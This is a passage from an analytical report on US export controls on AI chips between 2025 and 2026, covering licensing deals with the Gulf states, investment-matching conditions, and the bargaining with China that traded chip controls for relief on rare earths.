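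Commerce had also promised a replacement rule, but by July it was debating whether to issue one, according to industry sources in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). BIS did not formally remove most of the old rule until November 2026, 18 months after saying it would. Until then, companies were relying on a press release as their basis for ignoring a published regulation. Morrison Foerster notes that they couldn't be sure which parts still applied, since some provisions only restated what BIS was already telling exporters. Companies with good contacts in Washington could presumably ask, but others had to guess or pay for a law firm's interpretation.

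## The Gulf chip deals and the 2026 plan to tie licences to investment

Two days after the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil a data-centre campus that could hold more than a million chips. His administration had dropped worldwide quotas, but companies still needed licences to sell advanced chips to the Gulf. Over the next 18 months, the administration approved larger and larger sales there while asking for security promises and for investment in the United States.

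### Chips for a break with Huawei

BIS began requiring licences for the Gulf states in October 2023 because officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China. Approvals were slow under Biden, although his officials issued some licences for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) near the end of his term.

Much of the worry concerned G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had done business with Huawei and promised to end those ties, which meant removing Chinese equipment. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says G42's partnership with Microsoft was based largely on that promise. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

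American officials were bargaining here, but over the security risk itself, because a company that has given up Huawei's equipment has fewer ways and less reason to pass technology to China.

### The May 2025 agreements

The Abu Dhabi campus is meant to cover 10 square miles, with 5 gigawatts of capacity, which would make it the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building it and will operate it with American companies. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, and G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

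A Saudi project allows a rough estimate of how many chips the Abu Dhabi campus could hold. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, plans to run about 27,000 Nvidia chips on up to 84 megawatts. That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At the same rate, the first phase in Abu Dhabi could hold about 320,000 chips and the whole campus about 1.6 million.

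The United States planned to approve the export of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year to the UAE. A fifth would go to G42, and American cloud companies would own and operate most of the rest. Before Trump's trip, officials had at one point planned on about 100,000 a year. According to The Star, some of them felt the United States had got too little in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the agreement lacked detailed security conditions.

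The UAE did make security promises, undertaking to prevent diversion and to improve "Know-Your-Customer" checks, which establish who is really using a data centre. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington spoke of "dual investments" in the two countries.

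The UAE also made a much larger promise, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but has not broken this down into projects. That is $140 billion a year from a country whose economy produces a little over $500 billion annually, so it is safer to treat the figure as a statement of intent.

### Dollar for dollar

According to The Star, BIS would license chips to the UAE on the condition that Emirati investors put a dollar into American projects for every dollar of chips the country received.

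Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a broader condition, under which buyers must invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spend on AI infrastructure at home, and reports that it applied to Saudi Arabia too. Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, so this version would require much more investment. For the first phase in Abu Dhabi, it would require $30 billion, rather than just the cost of the chips. It is hard to know which version is right without the text of the agreements.

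BIS issued the first licences nearly five months after the May announcement. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, none of them for G42. A US official said the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount, and further licences were to depend partly on how those plans developed. Some Emirati officials were frustrated by the pace.

This sequence is better evidence of bargaining than the $1.4 trillion pledge, because it links particular licences to particular investments. Investment may not explain the whole delay, though, since some American officials also wanted tighter security terms.

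The investment condition can be linked to security in two ways, even though a new data centre in Texas does nothing to stop a chip in Abu Dhabi from reaching China. First, a government with a lot of money in the United States has a reason to keep its promises, because American officials could freeze its assets if it broke them. Second, if every dollar spent on chips for the Gulf brings another dollar of AI investment to the United States, the Gulf is less likely to overtake the United States in AI.

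The argument about frozen assets is weak here because the UAE already had American investments that could be frozen, which its ambassador put at a trillion dollars. The argument about keeping ahead is stronger, but it is also the argument for the Diffusion Rule's 50% limit, and it amounts to industrial steering.

It is also unclear how much new investment the condition produced. An investor that already puts large sums into American companies every year can presumably count some of that money towards the match. The money at least goes to projects rather than to the government, unlike the charges on chip sales to China.

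### From approval to delivery

On 19 November 2025, Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at an investment forum in Washington. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

If a GB300 is about as powerful as the best chip in the comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues, each company could buy the equivalent of 124,000 H100s, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a whole country over three years. The companies wanted far more. Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and G42's reported share of the UAE's allowance was 100,000 a year.

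The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* justified the approvals as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance" and said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

Deliveries have been slow. On 8 May, Al Otaiba announced that the first batch had reached the UAE (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). By August, another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips as part of an expansion that included a new data centre in the United States, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Humain's 27,000 chips are to arrive in stages from the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. Commerce had approved more than that almost a year earlier, so licences can't be the only constraint on the Saudi project.

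War has also disrupted the plans. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country and may put parts of it underground. The first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026.

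American officials wrote their security conditions to address smuggling and remote access, so they relied on measures such as guards and customer checks, which offer little protection against missiles.

### Licence-free chips for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS went much further. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it kept the licence requirement for the UAE in general but exempted a list of approved buyers:

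- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

If G42 and Core42 fail to "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, they will have to apply to stay on the list. BIS did not define the phrase. Becoming American could make the companies easier for U.S. courts and regulators to reach, and could also bring profits and jobs to the United States.

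The Commerce Secretary decides whether to add other buyers, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally take part in licensing, have no stated role.

BIS justified its trust in the UAE by praising the country's export controls and noting that an American export control officer works there. It also cited Emirati help in the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The change eased sales of military equipment and satellites as well, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, described it as a boost to relations between two allies.

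Only the point about export controls bears directly on whether chips will reach China. Rewarding a military partner is a legitimate foreign policy aim under the Export Control Reform Act, but it is more like Cold War linkage than an assessment of diversion. The investment figure is harder to connect with either.

On 23 November 2026 the administration announced a deal with Qatar for up to 300,000 chips through 2028. A third are for QAI, the state AI company, and the rest are for American companies' data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists security requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, which BIS will monitor. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the department's new name for AI.) It also mentions a May 2025 economic partnership worth "at least $1.2 trillion", more than five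 times Qatar's annual GDP. Commerce did not say that the chips depended on any of this money.

### Which conditions concern security

The Gulf deals combine several kinds of condition, and some have more than one effect.

| Condition | Effect on the risk that China gets the chips or uses them |
|---|---|
| Cutting AI ties with China | Lowers it |
| Checks on customers and on physical and remote access | Lowers it, if someone enforces them |
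| Reports to BIS and monitoring | Makes diversion easier to detect |
| Reserving most chips for American cloud companies | Probably lowers it, and gives those companies business |
| Turning G42 into an American company | May lower it, depending on what this means |
| Matching investment in the United States | Little or none |

Reserving chips for American cloud companies is the hardest to judge. Microsoft has more to lose than a local firm from breaking American law, so its data centres are probably safer places for chips. But four-fifths of the UAE's allowance is a valuable share of a new market, and American officials would have had reason to want it for American companies even if G42 posed no risk.

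The public can't check how strict the security conditions are, because Commerce has described them only in general terms. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours the exports, recommended clear public standards on site security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology, so that every trusted partner would follow the same rules. It also recommended a fixed timetable for deliveries, since chips lose much of their value when newer ones appear. Published standards would also make it easier to see when officials were refusing a licence for reasons other than security.

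### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

BIS also wrote in the July rule that it intended to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. It gave no reason for singling out the company.

MGX had used a stablecoin called USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, issues USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, here one dollar. The issuer usually keeps the buyers' dollars in safe assets and earns the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use.

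Trump's financial disclosure, published in June 2026, showed $263 million from the sale of a stake in World Liberty. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), reported that Middle Eastern investors, including some from the UAE, had arranged to invest $500 million for 49% of the company. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren said the buyer was the royal behind both G42 and MGX. She called the July rule corrupt and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

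The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty has denied that the investment had anything to do with chips. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced the decision, though a regulation would be unlikely to contain such evidence even if they had.

The stablecoin payment and Trump's income are well documented, but an exchange of chips for either is not. The administration had other motives for favouring the UAE, including the war and the promised investment. Still, officials named MGX without explaining why, while the president's family was doing business with it. When officials have this much discretion over licences, it is hard for them to dispel the suspicion that someone paid for a decision, even if the decision was proper.

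### A draft rule for every buyer

In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have extended parts of the Gulf model worldwide. Companies would have needed US permission for nearly all AI chip exports, including those to allies, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

The conditions became stricter with the size of the order. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarised them from reports by Reuters and Bloomberg:

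| Size of order or installation | Reported conditions |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Quick review, with possible exemptions |
| Up to 100,000 | Possible assurances from the buyer's government |
| Approaching 200,000 | Possible inspections by American officials |
| Over 200,000, owned by one company in one country | Security commitments and investment promises from the host government |

An exemption would have required the chipmaker to monitor its chips after export and the buyer to run software that prevented the chips from being joined into a large cluster. This was a sensible way to address the Diffusion Rule's weakness on small orders.

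Few projects would have reached the top step, for more than 200,000 chips in one country, though the Gulf projects might have. Nscale, a British company, was planning to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips, but across four sites in the United States and Europe.

Reports differ on what those buyers would have had to offer. Reuters described the condition as either investment or security guarantees, which would have let a trustworthy ally get its chips without investing anything. Bloomberg described strict security commitments as well as "matching" investment, at a ratio the draft left open, so even a country with perfect security would have had to invest.

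In the Gulf, BIS had already restricted sales because of a specific worry about China when the Trump administration asked for investment in return for relief. Britain and Germany needed no licences for ordinary purchases, so the draft would have created a new requirement for them and given the administration something to bargain over. Officials could have defended worldwide licensing as a measure against smuggling, as Biden's officials had, but that would justify the monitoring and inspections rather than the investment.

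Matching investment would require companies and governments building large data centres outside the United States to raise twice as much money, which is far easier for a Gulf state than for most companies. Tom's Hardware objected that it would double the cost of these data centres, but this is somewhat overstated, because a buyer who puts $10 billion into an American data centre owns an asset that may earn a profit.

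Commerce promised on 5 March that any new rules would not resemble Biden's, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". In *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, Freifeld (2026) reported that people familiar with the draft thought it also looked quite burdensome. For close allies, the draft would have been stricter than Biden's rule.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security. A serving official said the discussions had only been preliminary, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

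### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also set out to promote exports through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. On 1 April 2026, Commerce invited groups of companies to apply by the end of June. The law firm Simpson Thacher explains the terms in a client note, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

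Each consortium must offer a complete package: chips and related infrastructure, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. Its lead member must be headquartered in the United States. The hardware will normally meet the requirement for American content if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Americans must own at least 51% of the company that supplies the AI model. Chinese companies can't join, and the package can't include Chinese models, even free ones. It can include some Chinese hardware if the consortium discloses it.

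Approved consortia may get faster review of their export licences, priority for federal financing, and a place on a list of packages that American officials promote abroad. Faster review is very valuable because Commerce has reportedly had large backlogs and lost many of its staff.

A quicker decision need not be more lenient, since BIS can still refuse a dangerous sale. The ban on Chinese suppliers also has a security purpose, because their equipment might contain back doors. But knowing how much of a server's value comes from American factories doesn't help officials judge whether its buyer will pass it to the Chinese army. As with encryption in the 1990s, companies can export more easily if they organise their business the way officials want, though this time officials are open about the commercial aim.

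### Does selling more chips keep Huawei out?

The administration's main security argument for the Gulf deals is that countries unable to buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that the new policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's had driven countries there towards China.

This argument has considerable merit. Moving a large data centre from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's would be expensive, so a country that builds with American chips will probably keep buying them. That would give the United States continuing influence over how the country uses the chips, and deny Huawei sales that could pay for better ones. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador said the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging, which is what Sacks would have predicted.

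But Huawei had little to offer. In 2025 it offered potential Emirati customers a few thousand previous-generation Ascend 910B chips, along with remote access to better systems in China, and by July it had won little business. Sacks took the offer as a reason to move faster, while other officials took its small size as evidence that Huawei could not compete. The estimate of Chinese production capacity cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues supports the second view. G42 had also promised to leave Huawei in 2024, when American licences were scarce, so restrictions combined with the prospect of access could also draw customers away from Huawei.

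Huawei may become a more serious rival, which would strengthen the argument for selling early. But that argument supports selling under strict security conditions, not asking for investment in return. Requiring matching investment makes American chips more expensive to obtain, and waiting for investment plans delays their delivery. Huawei was courting Emirati customers in the summer of 2025, months before the first American licences were issued.

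## Chip controls in trade talks with China, 2025 to 2026

From the spring of 2025, the Trump administration negotiated with China over the controls while making chip deals with the Gulf states. The United States and China had raised tariffs on each other's goods, and both then imposed new export controls. Each later suspended some of its controls in return for relief from the other's.

### The H20 and the rare earths

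On 9 April 2025 American officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Five days later they said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. These were the H20's strong points, and total processing performance (TPP) does not measure them.

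Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In January, before the April ban on the H20, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, had warned the administration that the chip could help China develop advanced AI.

Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia expected to take $5.5 billion in charges. The ban also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia's actual charge was $4.5 billion. It was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and forecast that it would lose about $8 billion in sales in the next, or 15% of the revenue it would otherwise have expected (Nvidia, 2025). Lifting the ban would therefore benefit a large American company as well as China, which makes it harder to say whom a later concession was for.

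China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for each export of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The shortages that followed threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026).

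### Chip design software

Chinese chip designers depend heavily on design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. In late May 2025, between rounds of trade talks in Geneva and London, BIS restricted sales of this software to China through is-informed letters. Export Compliance Daily (2025) dates Cadence's letter to 23 May and Synopsys's to 29 May. BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, less than six weeks after the first letter.

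The United States issued no public rule, so it published no reasoning for the ban. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described an exchange in which China would deliver rare earths and the United States would remove its "countermeasures", according to Zafar in *US-China Trade Deal “Signed and Sealed,” Says Lutnick*. That is an odd word for a control on a dangerous technology, since a countermeasure responds to another government's action. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, thought a lasting ban would have been so disruptive that this one looked like a tactic to force progress in the talks.

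Like the restriction on ethane in the same weeks, the restriction on the software was most likely used for bargaining, because the software was as useful to a Chinese weapons designer in July as it had been in May.

### "A negotiating chip"

The H20 ban is harder to classify, because officials contradicted one another about it and sometimes contradicted themselves.

In June 2025, administration officials denied that export controls were part of a bargain with China. At a House committee hearing on 12 June, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any controls to gain leverage in the trade talks. Kessler said that officials imposed controls after "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, also before Congress that month, denied that the London agreement was a "quid pro quo". Asked whether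 the administration planned to ease chip controls, he said it had "done just the opposite" and cited the H20 ban.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20. Three officials explained the reversal the next day:

- Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", as The Japan Times reported.
- Bessent called the ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).
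- David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said it "was all part of the overall trade negotiation".

Bessent still wouldn't call it a quid pro quo and preferred the word "mosaic". On 23 July, Lutnick said more bluntly that the United States had offered to lift the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets. He added that the president had decided China could buy the chips "if things are going well with China", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). That condition concerns relations between the two countries rather than the chip or its users.

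Officials also gave reasons for selling the H20 that were unrelated to magnets. Bessent said the H20 could go on sale if Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip, and suggested that they did. Sacks called the H20 "heavily deprecated". Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

The availability of a foreign equivalent is a fair reason to relax a control, but being able to make an equivalent chip doesn't mean being able to make as many. The estimate cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues put the production capacity of Chinese chipmakers at about a twentieth of Nvidia's that year. When an interviewer asked Bessent why the administration had changed its mind since April, he talked about the trade talks in Geneva and London, which suggests that Huawei's progress was at most a supporting reason.

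Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to Lutnick in a letter on 27 July, published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). They argued that the July remarks contradicted Kessler's testimony and that the administration had misled the public in either April or July.

This slightly overstates the case. Kessler was talking about why officials impose controls, while Lutnick and Bessent were talking about how officials later used one. The ban came a month before the Geneva talks, and members of both parties had already raised the security concern. Officials most likely restricted the H20 for security reasons and then found that China would give something in return for lifting the ban. If so, the control gained a second purpose within about three months.

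The magnets may not fully explain why President Trump lifted the ban either. The letter cites a New York Times report that he had decided to do so by the end of an hour-long meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the chip sales to China.

### The affiliates rule

BIS's next action, at the end of September, had a much stronger security justification. A company on the Entity List can set up a legally separate subsidiary under another name. Before the September action, that subsidiary could buy American goods until BIS found and listed it, and the owner could then start another.

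The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) closed this gap by automatically extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The rule adds separate holdings together, so it covers a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. It also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule covers the third even though the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter.

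Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise them even for an honest mistake. The US Treasury had used the same 50% test in its financial sanctions for years, so many exporters already knew how to apply it. The rule covered about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025).

The rule responded to a workaround, much like the 2023 change that caught Nvidia's A800. BIS consulted the departments of Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury, and concluded that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" American security or foreign policy interests. The rule's docket number starts with 250509, apparently a date, so work on it had probably begun by early May. That also counts slightly against the idea that BIS devised the rule for the autumn talks.

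Officials still chose when to publish the rule, and they published it shortly after trade talks in Madrid. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) counted it among a string of new restrictions that had appeared within 20 days of the talks.

### China's controls of October 2025

China responded on 9 October, ten days after the United States announced the affiliates rule. It added five more rare earths to its control list, along with some processing equipment and some materials for batteries and industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths, so a South Korean magnet maker could have needed Beijing's permission to supply a German carmaker.

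The United States had long used the foreign direct product rule to apply its chip controls to goods made abroad, but China had never used its export controls this way. China also adopted its own 50% ownership rule, which White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes as a direct response to the American one.

China also gave familiar reasons for its controls. MOFCOM said that rare earths had important military uses, that the controls would help China meet its non-proliferation obligations, and that exporters with civilian customers would get their licences. In the same statement it accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security, and pointed out that the American control list had over 3,000 items while China's had about 900.

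Some of this may be sincere, since dysprosium is used in missiles. But the timing and the copied ownership rule suggest that China also wanted something to bargain with. The next day, Trump threatened to add a 100% tariff and to control exports of all critical software, which would have gone far beyond the May letters.

### The autumn truce

Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in South Korea. MOFCOM's account of the outcome paired a one-year US suspension of the affiliates rule with a one-year Chinese suspension of the controls of 9 October.

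The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) includes both promises among many others. China would buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year through 2028 and stop shipping certain fentanyl ingredients to North America, and the United States would cut tariffs. Neither government's account mentions advanced AI chips.

The American and Chinese accounts differ on minerals. The White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which it called the "de facto removal" of every control China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the October measures and to "study and refine specific plans". China's licensing requirement for seven rare earths, which had caused the shortages in the spring, stayed in force.

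BIS suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November, six weeks after adopting it. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) doesn't mention the trade deal. The notice also doesn't withdraw BIS's finding that the old standard was inadequate, so by its own reasoning BIS was leaving a known gap open for a year. BIS expected the suspension to result in 245 fewer licence applications, a small number for 20,000 firms. But it generally presumes denial for listed companies, which discourages applications, so the count could greatly understate the trade at stake.

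The evidence of a bargain is better here than for the H20, where it consists mainly of interviews. Both governments announced the exchange.

### What happened when the suspension ran out

The affiliates rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. In September, the two governments had agreed to extend the truce until 10 January 2027, and each published its part of the extension on 9 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no security reason for the delay and never mentions China. MOFCOM also said little about extending its suspension of the rare earth controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

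China also extended its suspension of a 24% tariff, port fees on American-linked ships, and trade restrictions on 27 American organisations, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. On 24 November it extended its suspension of controls on some dual-use exports to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) describes these controls as restrictions on critical minerals.

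Two months is little time for businesses. An American supplier negotiating with a Chinese firm half-owned by a listed company can't know whether a February delivery will be legal.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Commerce announced tighter rules on chips in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, any further extension is expected to wait until G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

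### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that month that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect.

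The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft gives China much less leverage than its minerals do. China's best-known models are open-weight, and its government can't withhold copies that people have already downloaded. American companies also have strong models of their own, but few sources of refined dysprosium outside China. The draft would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. The draft would also give China another set of controls it could offer to suspend.

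### The case for bargaining

A control on an ageing chip loses value as the buyer's alternatives improve. The right to buy H20s was probably worth more to China in 2025 than it would be a few years later, so American negotiators had a reason to trade it while China still wanted it.

The rare earths that the United States wanted in return also mattered to its security. Missiles meant to deter China contain rare earth magnets, and even the Democrats' letter calls critical minerals "a known vulnerability" of the defence industry. The Export Control Reform Act lists a strong defence industrial base among its aims, so trading chips for magnets is easier to reconcile with the law than trading them for soybeans would be. The trade also gives the United States time to develop other supplies, because a mine or refinery outside China takes years to build.

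This argument is quite strong for the H20, which has less than a sixth of an H100's TPP. It is weaker for the far more powerful H200, which the administration opened to case-by-case licensing in January 2026. It doesn't work at all for the design software, because BIS created that restriction during the talks, so lifting it gave up no control that existed before them.

### The case against

Jake Sullivan's view that strong chip controls should not be negotiable follows from the goal of keeping the largest possible lead over China. If AI is going to decide the military balance, a year's supply of magnets is not worth giving up part of that lead. Someone who thinks the H20 chip makes little difference to the balance can accept Sullivan's principle and still approve of trading it for magnets.

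Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are a weaker chokepoint than Washington believes. Smugglers get around the controls, and developers can make up for scarce hardware with more efficient methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Countries also gain from spreading AI through their economies, as well as from training the largest models.

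This is a better argument against relying on chip controls than against trading them, because a government whose controls are losing their effect should want to trade them early. The DeepSeek example is also less clear than it looks. Moolenaar says a bipartisan investigation found that H20s played a significant role in the rise of companies such as DeepSeek, and Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese firms.

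Its complaint about unpredictability is more convincing. The Netherlands and Japan gave up sales of chipmaking tools after American officials told them that the purpose was to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, said in July 2025 that allies would now wonder why they should restrict such sales when the United States was prepared to trade away its own controls. In his view, China had been trying for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded."

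### What each side obtained

Most of the concessions each side won removed measures that the other had only recently introduced, so it is more useful to compare the position before the dispute with that at the end of November 2026.

| Item | Before April 2025 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 | China could buy it without a licence | China can buy it with one |
| Chip design software | Available to most Chinese firms | The same |
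| Firms half-owned by listed companies | Unrestricted unless BIS listed them too | The same, until 10 January |
| Seven rare earths, including dysprosium | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Five more rare earths, and foreign goods made with Chinese ones | No licence needed | The same, until 10 January |
| Gallium, germanium and other minerals for American buyers | Restricted | Some restrictions suspended until 27 January |

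The United States is roughly back where it started on chips and software, but China has kept the rare earth licensing system that did the most damage. Reuters found that rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but has made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. The relief from China's gallium and germanium controls is a real gain for the United States because those controls predated the dispute, but China can end it in January.

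For more than a year, the truce has held off China's October controls, which could have disrupted factories far beyond the United States. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters that, strategically, the United States had "gained nothing", which seems too harsh. But China adopted those controls partly in response to the affiliates rule, so to that extent the United States gave up the rule to get rid of controls that the rule had provoked.

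Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned to carry out its promises "step by step". This is sensible bargaining, because a partial supply of minerals gives the other side a reason to keep negotiating. The United States is doing something similar by suspending the affiliates rule without withdrawing it, but this has a drawback that China's approach doesn't have. While the rule is suspended, a company on the Entity List can keep buying American technology through a subsidiary that BIS hasn't found.

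## Paying for export licences: the 15 and 25 per cent charges

China was to ease its restrictions on magnets in exchange for the H20, but President Trump also wanted money from Nvidia. In August 2025 he said he would license the chip if the company gave the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. AMD was to do the same for its MI308. In December he extended the idea to the much more powerful H200 and raised the rate to 25%.

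### Fifteen per cent of very little

Trump described the first arrangement as payment for the licences. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) reports that he said if he was going to grant them, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something." That demand was unrelated to what the chip could do for the Chinese army.

The government can't have received much from Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reported that the company shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July 2025 and left them out of its next forecast. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, thought sales might reach $5 billion in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded, which would have brought the government $750 million. The issues didn't recede, and in a later annual report Nvidia put its H20 revenue under the August licences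 at about $60 million. The government's 15% share of that would be $9 million, while Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to October was $57 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It is unclear whether Nvidia paid the $9 million.

### Two documents for one charge

Trump announced the H200 arrangement on 8 December 2025 and said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and others. The Congressional Research Service points out that he didn't say what the government would get 25% of. Two documents that took effect on the same day in January 2026 clarified this.

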